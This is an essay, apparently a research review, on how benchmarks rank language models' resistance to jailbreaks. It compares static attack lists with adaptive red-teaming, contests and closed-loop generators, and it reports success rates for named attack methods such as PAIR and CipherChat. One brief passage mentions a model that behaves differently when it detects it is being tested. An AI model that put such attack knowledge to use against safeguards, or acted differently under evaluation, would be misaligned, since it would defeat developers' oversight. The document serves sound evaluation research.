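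The models receive the same requests, but only the hosted ones keep their developers' safeguards. When Timm and colleagues sent their goals without any attack, Anthropic's service blocked every request before Claude Fable 5 could respond. Google's service blocked nearly all the biological requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the cyber or explosives ones. A gap between a hosted model and an open-weight one may therefore come from a filter. The comparison is fair if the question is what an attacker would face, but it does not show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

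Gray Swan gets its attacks from prize competitions. It has held 19 public challenges since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. The contestants do not know which models they are attacking. A new version of the contest, aimed at AI agents, offers a further $300,000 in prизes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

The contests produce their own ranking. In the November 2026 challenge, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Contestants could adapt to each model, so the rates for different models come from different prompts. The company keeps its fixed benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

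MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how much an attack worsens a model's behaviour. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, start with 1,200 plain requests in 12 categories of harm. They send these to a model, and a judge decides which responses are safe. An automated attack generator then turns each request into several attack prompts, all single messages that require no access to the model's internal signals. The same judge assesses the new responses. The headline result is

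resilience gap = safe share for plain requests − safe share under attack.

According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, attacks lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models and lowered the grades of 35 of them. This draft version does not name the models, so it provides no public ranking.

The subtraction helps when some goals are not really harmful. In the earlier example, model B looked safer than A only because it refused most of the 30 harmless goals. Suppose that, without an attack, each model answers the same harmless goals as it did under attack but none of the harmful ones. The harmless answers then cancel out, leaving a resilience gap of 7 points for A and 21 for B, so A correctly ranks as safer.

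The gap can also mislead on its own. A model that falls from 95% safe to 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points. Another that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of only 10 points, but it is less safe both with and without an attack. Goel and colleagues report both percentages alongside the gap, so readers can catch such cases.

### Developers can train against a fixed set

A developer that obtains a fixed set of attacks can train its model to resist them. The model's score then improves even if it remains weak against other attacks, as R2D2 was against PAIR. NIST says a key challenge for benchmarking is that leading models are becoming more robust to known static attacks. AIMS lists HarmBench, in the direct form that HELM Safety uses, as saturated, which usually means the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

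Testers can respond by keeping their prompts secret, as Gray Swan does. MLCommons also withholds an official set of plain requests from developers, though its draft jailbreak benchmark drew on the public practice set. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues found the harmless goals in Chu and colleagues' study only because they could read them.

FAR.AI answers differently, saying that it partly intends developers to train against its attacks. A developer can easily train a model on 500 known prompts, but resisting most of 100 million combinations would require a defence against the building blocks. In its published Minimal Standard, FAR.AI asks developers for this kind of defence, using methods that competitors already use.

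This is a good reason for developers to train against the test, but it doesn't make the ranking fully valid. If one developer prepares for FAR.AI's building blocks and another prepares for different attacks, the first will rank higher even if their models are equally safe overall. The problem is likely to grow in later editions, because FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted copy of its results so they could improve their defences.

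### The set may carry traces of other models

HELM Safety includes a benchmark whose prompts come from conversations in which people attacked Anthropic's models, as Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* explains. HELM uses these prompts as a fixed list for every developer's models. An attack developed on one version of a model can also work on the next. In an earlier FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public attack developed for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model.

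The mix of attacks can determine the safety ranking even when every model receives the same ones. Suppose one technique succeeds 40% of the time against model A and 10% against model B, while another succeeds 10% of the time against A and 30% against B. If each technique supplies half the prompts, the attack success rate is 25% for A and 20% for B, so B looks safer. If the first technique supplies only a quarter of the prompts, the rates become 17.5% and 25%, and A looks safer. This is a realistic possibility, since MLCommons found that how well a given technique worked varied widely between models.

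Careful selection can reduce the problem. For one of its test sets, Scale AI had people write 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any particular model. The person who chose among the prompts had not seen any model's responses. FAR.AI went further in one respect by choosing combinations of 67 building blocks at random. The building blocks themselves can still carry traces of particular models, because people published each one after it had worked against a model.

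Arena's ranking of agents uses requests from real conversations, so no attack-writing model can have favoured any model in the ranking. 凤凰网 reports that compliance ranged from 3.6% of runs for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. But a model that does well on these requests may still fail against someone who deliberately attacks it.

In NIST's analysis of data from a red-teaming competition, attacks that succeeded against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A set of attacks developed on weak models may therefore exaggerate the lead of robust models, since many of the attacks will fail against them. Models that differ greatly in robustness would usually still be ranked in the right order, but the origin of the attacks could easily decide which of two similarly robust models comes first.

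### A static test measures a floor

FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard ["a floor, not a clean bill of health"]. A persistent attacker can rewrite a prompt after a model refuses it, but none of the 1,500 variants includes this step.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested the four services in spring 2026 and obtained a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours. This is consistent with FAR.AI's zeros, because the GAO tested earlier in the year and needed only one plan from each service, whereas a universal jailbreak must work on 54 of 72 goals. But a zero doesn't mean that Claude or ChatGPT would not help with an attack.

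Static attacks show only the minimum vulnerability of a model, but that is enough for some decisions. A stronger attacker can also use the static attacks, so better methods cannot make Grok 4.5 harder to break than FAR.AI found it. An adaptive method could reverse the order of Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 on cost only if it found universal jailbreaks for Claude at an average of less than $58 each. A customer choosing between those two models can therefore learn a good deal from the static test. The test is less useful for choosing between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because it shows only that both passed, and an adaptive attack might find either one easier to break.

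## The case for giving each model the strongest attack against it

A real attacker can answer a refusal by rewording the request or changing technique, and needs only one approach that works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore argue that what matters is how well a defence holds up against the strongest possible attacker. This attacker knows how the defence works and has no artificial limit on computing power. Safety is then a worst-case quantity. In the notation used earlier, the worst-case rate of a target L is

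r = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 for at least one τ in S ], with P drawn from 𝒟,

where S is the set of all attacks open to the attacker. A static test instead measures how often the attacks on one list succeed.

On this view, identical prompts are an unequal test if they suit one target better than another. In the earlier example, which model looked safer depended on how many prompts came from each of the two techniques. A real attacker would soon drop whatever wasn't working and use the first technique on A and the second on B, succeeding 40% of the time on A and 30% on B. B is therefore safer, regardless of how the testers mix the techniques.

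The attacker can also pick a technique for each goal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring defences by the most effective attack on each test item, averaged over the items. In the example, the less effective technique succeeded 10% of the time against each model. If these percentages are shares of goals, the attacker's success rate is between 40% and 50% against A and between 30% and 40% against B, depending on how many goals both techniques achieve.

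### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had the same argument earlier about adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Some kept proposing defences that withstood fixed or weak attacks, and others promptly broke them. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends that developers attack the finished defence using their knowledge of how it works, and compares this to evaluating a model on test data.

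By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences, although the developers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Developers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank dozens of models, because each model's score would depend on how well an expert had attacked it.

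Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that automated attacks could still be effective. They ran four attack methods with fixed settings and counted an image as a failure if any of the four fooled the classifier. For 48 of 49 models, robust accuracy (the share of images still labeled correctly under attack) was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Every model faced the same four methods, but each method searched anew for image alterations that fooled that particular model.

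### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 defences for language models. For each one, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, from options including automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on carefully arranged prompts let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks.

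These figures are strong evidence that static tests overstate safety, but they can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original benchmark and warn that the results are not necessarily comparable. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for AI agents, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best on a static benchmark. A developer who chose a defence by its static score could therefore choose badly.

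Adaptive attacks can also separate models that tie on a static test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or its successor, Claude Fable 5. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks did not separate the two models either, succeeding at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1.

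Part of that last rise came from the model answering more often. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. A search that makes many attempts succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5, but among answered prompts the rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. The success rate of a single-attempt attack rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1, and the gap persisted among answered prompts. The study treats only the single-attempt result as a real loss of robustness. An attacker would care about both results, since a refusal stops an attack whatever the reason for it.

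### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, offers a way to reconcile fixed and tailored tests. It asks testers to state what they want to show before they choose a harness, the structure of prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which a model carries out a task. Different claims need different set-ups:

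| Claim | Recommended set-up |
|---|---|
| A model is capable of a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up for that model, with the tools and budget a capable user would have |
| Model A outperforms model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses |
| A model's safeguards are sufficient | The strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount |

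The result of the first kind of test can depend on the budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of cyberattack skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says that testers should report such a score as a lower bound. For safeguards, it cites the institute's test of GPT-5.5, in which experts found a universal jailbreak and built a custom harness to strengthen the attack. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a narrower claim. OpenAI also warns that a test with far more resources than real attackers have can exaggerate the danger.

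Part of the dispute arises because FAR.AI made a controlled comparison of models, while Nasr and colleagues tested whether safeguards were sufficient. Grok 4.5 can have more universal jailbreaks than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a shared list of attacks even if both models' safeguards are inadequate against a determined expert.

But readers usually want a safety ranking to show that A's safeguards withstand strong attackers better than B's, which combines the second claim with the third. The playbook has no set-up for that. A shared set-up may produce attacks that are far from the worst case for one of the models, but using the strongest attack on each model makes it harder to attribute the difference to the models. The nearest guidance, which concerns capabilities, is that testers who compare systems under separately optimised set-ups should label the comparison as such. OpenAI says that tailoring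 the harness to each task and system would be ideal for drawing out a model's best performance, but is currently impractical.

### The bias from uneven search

Any search for attacks has to stop somewhere, and a successful attack that it hasn't found makes the model look safer. Let e be the share of goals that some attack in S would achieve but the search misses. If the judge makes no mistakes, the measured rate is r − e, which is a lower bound on the worst-case rate r. For two models,

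measured difference = (r_A − r_B) − (e_A − e_B).

Suppose the true worst-case rates are 40% for A and 50% for B, so A is safer by 10 points. The table shows the rates that three different searches would find.

| Goals missed by the search | Measured rate of A | Measured rate of B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points on each model | 25% | 35% | A |
| Half of the achievable goals on each model | 20% | 25% | A |
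| 5 points on A, 25 points on B | 35% | 25% | B |

In the last row, the measured difference is (40 − 50) − (5 − 25) = 10 points, so A looks worse only because the search worked better on it. A weak search doesn't change the ranking if it is about equally weak on both models. The order reverses when the search misses more on B than on A by more than the true gap, which here is 10 points.

In Croce and Hein's results, two image classifiers switched rank when tested with the same four attacks. Zhang and Xu had reported a robust accuracy of 68.7% for their classifier, and Alayrac and colleagues had reported 56.3% for theirs. Under the four attacks, the figures were 36.45% and 56.03%. Zhang and Xu's classifier went from 12 points ahead to almost 20 points behind because their own test had overstated its robust accuracy by at least 32 points, while Alayrac and colleagues' test had overstated theirs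 by very little.

Some defences make attacks harder to find without making the model much safer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, excluded three kinds of defence for this reason. One kind removes the internal signal that many attacks follow, another makes the classifier's decisions partly random, and the third runs an optimisation on every input. A language model's filter could have a similar effect if it returned the same short refusal to every suspicious prompt. The generator would learn little from each failure, though some prompt might still get past the filter.

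A tester can estimate how often a search misses a weakness by running it on a model known to have that weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their search succeeds on them. If the search finds the weakness in six runs out of ten, a failed run on another model is weak evidence of safety. The estimate applies to the ranked models only if the search works about as well on them as on the control. A model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested would break that assumption.

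### When the strongest attack breaks every model

In 2025, PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, published a leaderboard in which its adaptive tool reached a 100% attack success rate on 37 of 41 models. Those 37 tied at the maximum, just as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol later tied at zero in FAR.AI's test. A worst-case rate of 100% for nearly every model is an accurate warning to developers, but it doesn't help a customer choose a model.

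Kaur explains why a search can succeed too often to be informative. Suppose a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the campaign breaks the safe model 85% of the time, a failure is only one and a half times as likely if the model is safe, and if it breaks both 90% of the time, a failure is no evidence either way. The attack success rate against the unsafe model is 90% in all three cases, so judging how informative a search is also requires its success rate against safe models.

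The average number of attempts that PRISM Eval's tool needed to break a model varied more than 300-fold between models, so testers could still rank the models by effort when they couldn't rank them by success. But another attack might need far fewer attempts against a model that took this tool many. Uneven search can therefore distort a ranking by effort too, by making a model look hard to break when the tester has missed an easier attack.

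### A closed loop produces different tests

In closed-loop testing, each result helps determine the next test. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to seven models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Every model was given the same 1,000 rounds on each set of text tests.

The system begins by testing each of 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection or false claims stated with confidence. For most later rounds it draws a random number for every category and tests the one with the highest draw. If a category has produced f failures in n tests, the draw comes from the distribution

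Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), whose average is (f + 1)/(n + 2).

After one test, the average draw is 67% for a category in which the model failed and 33% for one in which it passed. After ten passes in a row, it is 8%. More tests therefore go to the categories where the model seems weak, and two models that fail early in different categories then get different tests. In one run of 99 rounds, the target passed all 12 tests in the initial scan and failed the next one. Of the 87 rounds after the scan, 58 went to two categories.

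For every model with a static baseline, the closed loop found more failures than the unchanged benchmark prompts did. But it missed some weaknesses that the static prompts had exposed. On tests of whether a model uses tools only within its authority, the closed loop recorded no failures for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6, although static prompts had produced failures in all four. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of these tests each model received, so the zeros may be based on very few tests.

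They present their comparison of closed-loop and static results by ability as descriptive, because the underlying test items may differ. The same caution applies to comparisons between targets under the closed loop. The rounds also aren't independent. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial however many prompts it contains, because every prompt depends on those before it. A single run of 1,000 rounds therefore can't show how much a model's score would change if the search were repeated and took a different path. CAISI's five tailored runs per model give at least some idea of this variation.

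### Matching or pricing the effort

Defenders of adaptive rankings reply that testers can put equal effort into attacking every model by using the same generator, method and budget. The attack success rates then estimate comparable quantities, in the sense used by Chouldechova and colleagues. The attacks are also closer to a real threat than a list of old prompts, and they are tailored to each model, unlike FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks.

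However, a matched budget does not guarantee an equally good search. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several methods the same number of queries to one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Their own method found 47 vulnerabilities, another automated method 23, a set of templates 18 and human experts 12. When Zhang and colleagues varied the generator and judge against Kimi K2.6, the average failure rate ranged from 12.7% to 57.8% depending on the generator. The choice of generator accounted for 73.9% of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge for 5.6%.

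Those experiments show how much search quality can vary on one target. A ranking is in greater danger when the same search works well on one target and badly on another, and Croce and Hein's data show this happening under equal effort. One of their four methods took 100 steps against each classifier. Used alone, it put two of them in the wrong order, giving Zhang and Xu's a robust accuracy of 71.4% and Alayrac and colleagues' 60.17%. The other methods exposed the weakness in Zhang and Xu's classifier that this one had missed.

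Using several dissimilar methods is therefore safer than giving one method a larger budget. It also lets testers see where a method falls short. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes an index from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench, that measures how close each attack comes to the smallest change that fools each image classifier. Language models have no equally simple scale, but testers can compare each method with the best result any method achieved on the same model and goal.

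Instead of matching effort across models, testers can measure what it costs. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a successful attack, because a low success rate may still matter if attempts are cheap. If independent attempts cost $2 each and 1% of them work, a success costs $200 on average, which many attackers could afford. Testers can still use this cost to distinguish models after their attack success rates have all reached 100%. But it is only the lowest cost the tester found, and it can fall suddenly when someone publishes a better attack.

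RobustBench published two robust accuracy figures for each classifier. The first is measured under Croce and Hein's standard attacks, and the second is the lowest anyone has obtained, including with attacks tailored to that model. For the top classifier in 2021, the figures were 66.58% and 66.56%, so the additional attacks made almost no difference. A large gap would suggest that the standard attacks were poorly suited to a model. The second figure is closer to the worst case, but it also depends on how hard people have tried to break the model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two public models that some attacks might already be overfitted to them.

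## Whether changing the generator changes the order of the models

Zhang and colleagues' tests of Kimi K2.6 showed that a model's score can change greatly with the choice of generator. The ranking may still stay the same, because a generator that does badly against Kimi K2.6 may do equally badly against every other model. An experiment with only one target model cannot show whether the ranking changes.

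One can split the success rate of a generator g against a target t into four parts:

rate(g, t) = m + G(g) + T(t) + F(g, t)

Here m is the average over all pairs. G(g) is the number of points by which the generator beats that average across all targets, and T(t) is the number of points by which the target is easier to break than average across all generators. F(g, t), the fit, is what remains. It is large when a generator happens to be good at the very thing that one target resists badly. For two targets under the same generator,

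rate(g, A) − rate(g, B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [F(g, A) − F(g, B)].

G(g) cancels when A and B are compared under the same generator, so a generator that is better or worse overall shifts both scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The order changes when the difference in fit is larger than the difference between the targets and has the opposite sign. Measuring fit requires running each of several generators against each of several targets.

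### Generators that fall behind their targets

Panfilov and three co-authors (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of generators and targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* to find out what happens to red teaming once targets become more capable than their attackers. The models came from different families and varied in size, and the attack methods imitated human red-teamers. The researchers first fine-tuned the generators not to refuse, so that a failed attack would reflect a lack of skill rather than a refusal. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

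More capable models were better generators, but their attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the generator. Success rates were also higher for generators that scored well on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that skill at persuasion matters as well as general ability. Panfilov et al. used these trends to derive a law that predicts how often attacks on a given target will succeed from the capability gap between generator and target.

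A simple curve with this shape is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k + b × (capability of generator − capability of target).

The success rate is p. The constant k is higher for a target with weaker safeguards, and b sets how steeply success rises as the generator pulls ahead. Take an older and a newer target with identical safeguards (k = 0) and let b = 2. The older target has a capability of 0 and the newer one a capability of 2, while the two generators have capabilities of 1 and 3. The curve then gives these success rates:

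| Generator | Older target | Newer target |
|---|---|---|
| Older (capability 1) | 88% | 12% |
| Newer (capability 3) | over 99% | 88% |

A tester who keeps using the older generator will report that the newer target is far safer, even though its safeguards have not improved. The low attack success rate is accurate for attackers who use the older generator, but those who use the newer one can break the newer target as easily as earlier attackers broke the older target.

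The order of the targets is the same in both rows of the table. If b is the same for every target, changing the generator moves all their log-odds (the left-hand side of the equation) by the same amount, so no target can overtake another. But a level effect can still spoil a ranking in two ways. First, a weak generator can push all the rates so close to zero that the targets can't be told apart. A change of generator that takes one target from 50% to 1.8% would take another from 30% to 0.8%, a difference of about one success on 100 goals. Second, testers may upgrade the generator but keep the old scores. In the table, the older target's archived score of 88% would then tie with the newer target's fresh score of 88%, even though the newer target does better against both generators.

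The order of the models can change if b differs between targets. Suppose two targets are equally capable, but the first has k = −1 and b = 1, and the second has k = −0.5 and b = 2. A generator one unit less capable than the targets succeeds 12% of the time against the first and 8% against the second. A generator one unit more capable than the targets succeeds 50% of the time against the first and 82% against the second. The second target therefore looks safer than the first with the weaker generator, but much less safe with the stronger one. This could happen if one developer trained its model to resist clumsy attacks and another trained its model to resist subtle ones.

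The trends that Panfilov and co-authors report support the claim that a generator's capability affects how often attacks succeed, but they do not establish how often changing the generator also changes the order of the models. Success can closely follow the capability gap between generator and target across hundreds of pairs even when individual targets change places from one generator to the next.

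### Capability and resistance to human attackers

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) presented evidence that a safety ranking of models doesn't look much like a capability ranking. Davies leads attacks on AI safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran a competition with Gray Swan in which people tried to break models in many different situations. Davies compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be a little more robust, but the summary published with the talk gives an R² of only 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models (a correlation of about 0.31).

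Davies credits the large gains to targeted investment by developers, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations and extra training against attacks. The institute took about ten minutes to break one model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. This comparison can't separate investment from capability, because the later model may have had more of both. A comparison within one model avoids this problem by holding capability constant. Davies's team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, so capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies calls time a rough metric, and the institute has eventually broken every model it has tried.

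*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, tested 13 attack methods against ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time against Qwen3-235B, a large model from 2025, and 61.9% of the time against Mistral 7B, a small one from 2023. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) found that larger models were clearly more robust if they had been trained on attacks, which is called adversarial training, but that size brought little improvement otherwise. A follow-up, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2025), found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from spending it on adversarial training, although larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

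These findings don't necessarily contradict the capability-gap law, because the law describes how results for a given target change with the generator, while Davies compared different targets that all faced the same pool of attackers. Targets can differ so much in their safeguards (k in the formula) that their capability has little visible effect on the results, even though a more capable generator still does better against every one of them.

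The choice of models and tests may also contribute to the low correlation. If capability explains half of the variation in robustness among a broad set of models, it would explain only 10% among models whose capabilities are spread a third as widely, other things being equal. The correlation would therefore be low if the models in the competition were closer in capability than Panfilov's, which covered a wide range of sizes. The choice of test may matter because GPQA covers science, whereas success at attacking correlated with social science scores, so a model can be much better than a human attacker at chemistry without being any harder to persuade.

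So the evidence that weak generators find fewer jailbreaks is stronger than the evidence that targets become harder to break just by becoming more capable. A tester whose generator is two years old has good reason to replace it. It is less certain how much that generator's results overstate the safety of the newest targets, because their developers may also have improved the safeguards.

### The attack method changes the order

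The best evidence of order effects comes from experiments that vary the attack method. Xu and colleagues used the 200 goals in HarmBench and the same main judge throughout, and ran each method with its original settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average success rate across the 13 methods, but the individual methods disagreed sharply about them:

| Attack method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Looks safer |
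|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 1.0% | 64.0% | Claude |
| PAIR | 14.0% | 54.5% | Claude |
| CipherChat | 42.5% | 15.5% | Gemini |
| ReNeLLM | 79.5% | 27.0% | Gemini |
| Average of all 13 | 23.2% | 23.6% | Claude, narrowly |

Gemini looks safer than Claude under eight of the 13 methods, although Claude has a slightly lower average rate. The safest model overall also varies by method. OpenAI's o1-mini has the lowest rate of all ten models under five methods, Gemini under three, Claude under two and Qwen2.5-Max under one, with ties under the other two.

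The four-part split shows how much this matters if methods stand in for generators. Differences between targets account for 37% of the variation in the 130 success rates, and differences between methods (level effects) account for 26%. The remaining 37% is fit mixed with chance, so the particular combination of method and target matters about as much as the target itself. With that much scatter, if two models are 10 points apart on average over many methods, a single method will put them in the wrong order roughly a third of the time. If they are 40 points apart, it will do so about 7% of the time.

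Some of the scatter is noise. Using only 200 goals accounts for about one percentage point of variation, but there are other sources too. The survey gives two different HarmBench values for some combinations of model and method. Against Claude, Flip's success rate is given as both 26.5% and 5%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's as both 18.5% and 37%. A 20-point gap under a single method is therefore weak evidence. The reversals in the table are more reliable, because all four gaps are larger than 20 points and none changes direction when the survey's other figures for Claude are used.

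Methods that use a language model to write the prompts seem to give especially inconsistent results. Xu and colleagues had each method produce ten prompts for each of 12 questions and measured how much the outcomes varied, on a scale from 0 (all ten prompts had the same result) to 0.5 (an even split). ReNeLLM averaged 0.44 and PAIR 0.31, while CodeAttacker, which has no generator, averaged 0.06. If two runs with different generators rank two target models differently, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

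Changing the attacker goals also changed the order. Xu and colleagues wrote a second set of goals that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench, in case developers had trained their models on the originals. Averaged over the 13 methods, o1-mini looked safer than Claude on HarmBench, with attack success rates of 16.8% and 23.2%, but less safe on the new goals, with rates of 26.2% and 21.7%. Those gaps are small, but two methods that had never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new goals. A ranking based on either method and the HarmBench goals would have made Qwen2.5-Max the safest model or tied for safest.

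*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers more methods. It describes a system in which AI agents read a paper about an attack method, write code for it and check the code against the paper. The system reproduced 30 methods, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the text alone. Under the original test conditions, the reproduced success rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 points, and the largest errors were 16 points too low and 20 too high. The reproduced rates were on average only 0.26 points higher, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

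Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 methods against ten models, with the same goals and with GPT-4o as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted several methods completely, yet one method succeeded 94% of the time and another 90%. The average was 29.5%. A range from 0% to 94% doesn't by itself show an order effect, because the other models' rates might rise and fall in step. But Fang and colleagues also grouped the methods by how they search:

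| Type of search | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Revision after each answer from the target | 71.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-4 looks slightly safer than the much newer GPT-5.1 under independent attempts, but GPT-5.1 looks far safer when the method revises its prompts. The first row averages only five methods, so a 30-point change in one method's result would close its 5.9-point gap. The swing of more than 50 points between the two rows is harder to dismiss. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps an attacker only if the attacker can learn something useful from the target's refusals. If so, a static benchmark would miss much of the danger for a model with informative refusals, but very little for a model without them.

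The format of the prompt had an even larger effect on some models. One family of formats succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. Fang and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at handling such formats also exposes it to attacks that use them. If so, a gain in this skill would make a target easier to break, the opposite of what the capability-gap law predicts. This may be another reason Davies found such a weak correlation.

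Both experiments mix the effect of the method with that of the generator. Each method ran with its original settings, so switching from PAIR to another method could also change or remove the model that writes the prompts. CipherChat and Flip, two of the methods in the survey, allow a cleaner comparison because neither needs a model to write the attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo looks safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet under CipherChat (9.5% against 42.5%) but less safe under Flip (62% against 26.5%), and the same is true on the new goals. The method can therefore change the order of the models even when there is no generator.

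### Attacks prepared on another model

Testers can also change the model on which they develop an attack. Xu and colleagues prepared prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and then used them on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). For each of the 13 methods they calculated a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = success rate on the new model / success rate on the source model.

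A ratio of 1 means that the attack works equally well on both models. The averages ranged from 0.14 for CipherChat to 2.62 for DrAttack, with PAIR at 1.34 and Flip at 1.32. Prompts from DrAttack, PAIR and Flip thus worked better on some new models than on the models the testers had developed them for. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model has stronger safeguards than the new one. A prompt that fails on a model with strong safeguards can still work on one with weaker safeguards.

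The averages make the effect look more general than it is. DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Claude in the main experiment. If prompts prepared on Claude worked 15% of the time on another model, the ratio for that pair would be 6, enough to pull up the average for all 12 pairs. Dividing the average success rate on the new models by the average on the four source models in the main results avoids this problem. For DrAttack, those rates were 11.4% and 26.1%, a ratio of 0.44. The ratio was 0.73 for PAIR and 0.52 for Flip. On average, then, all three methods succeeded less often when testers moved the prompts to a new model, though there were probably large exceptions for prompts prepared on Claude.

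A benchmark that transfers its attacks from one source model therefore tends to report lower attack success rates than one that attacks each target directly. This would change the order of the targets only if their rates fell by sufficiently different amounts. The survey reports averages over all the sources and new models, which show the typical drop but not whether Gemma 3 and Qwen3 would change places if the prompts came from Llama 3 instead of Claude.

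### The missing experiment on generators

A generator can work better against some targets than others, at least when developers train it alongside one of them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacking model and a defending model learned by playing against each other. The attacker succeeded on almost 56% of goals against the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, but the defender was relatively robust against it, as expected after such training. A ranking that used this attacker as the generator would favour the defender over a model whose developer had prepared for other attacks.

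There is little evidence on unrelated generators. Timm and colleagues' random and expert searches agreed, but that helps little here because neither search used a language model to revise the prompts. *ATTCK-R* (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among its targets, but takes all its generators from the Qwen-3 family because most other models refuse to write attacks. It leaves a comparison of different generators to future work.

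A more capable generator generally raises success rates, but as far as anyone has shown, it mainly affects the level of the rates rather than the order of the models. Changing the attack method has changed the order substantially, even between methods that use no generator, and changing the goals has changed it less. Transferring attacks usually lowers success rates, but its effect on the order is unknown.

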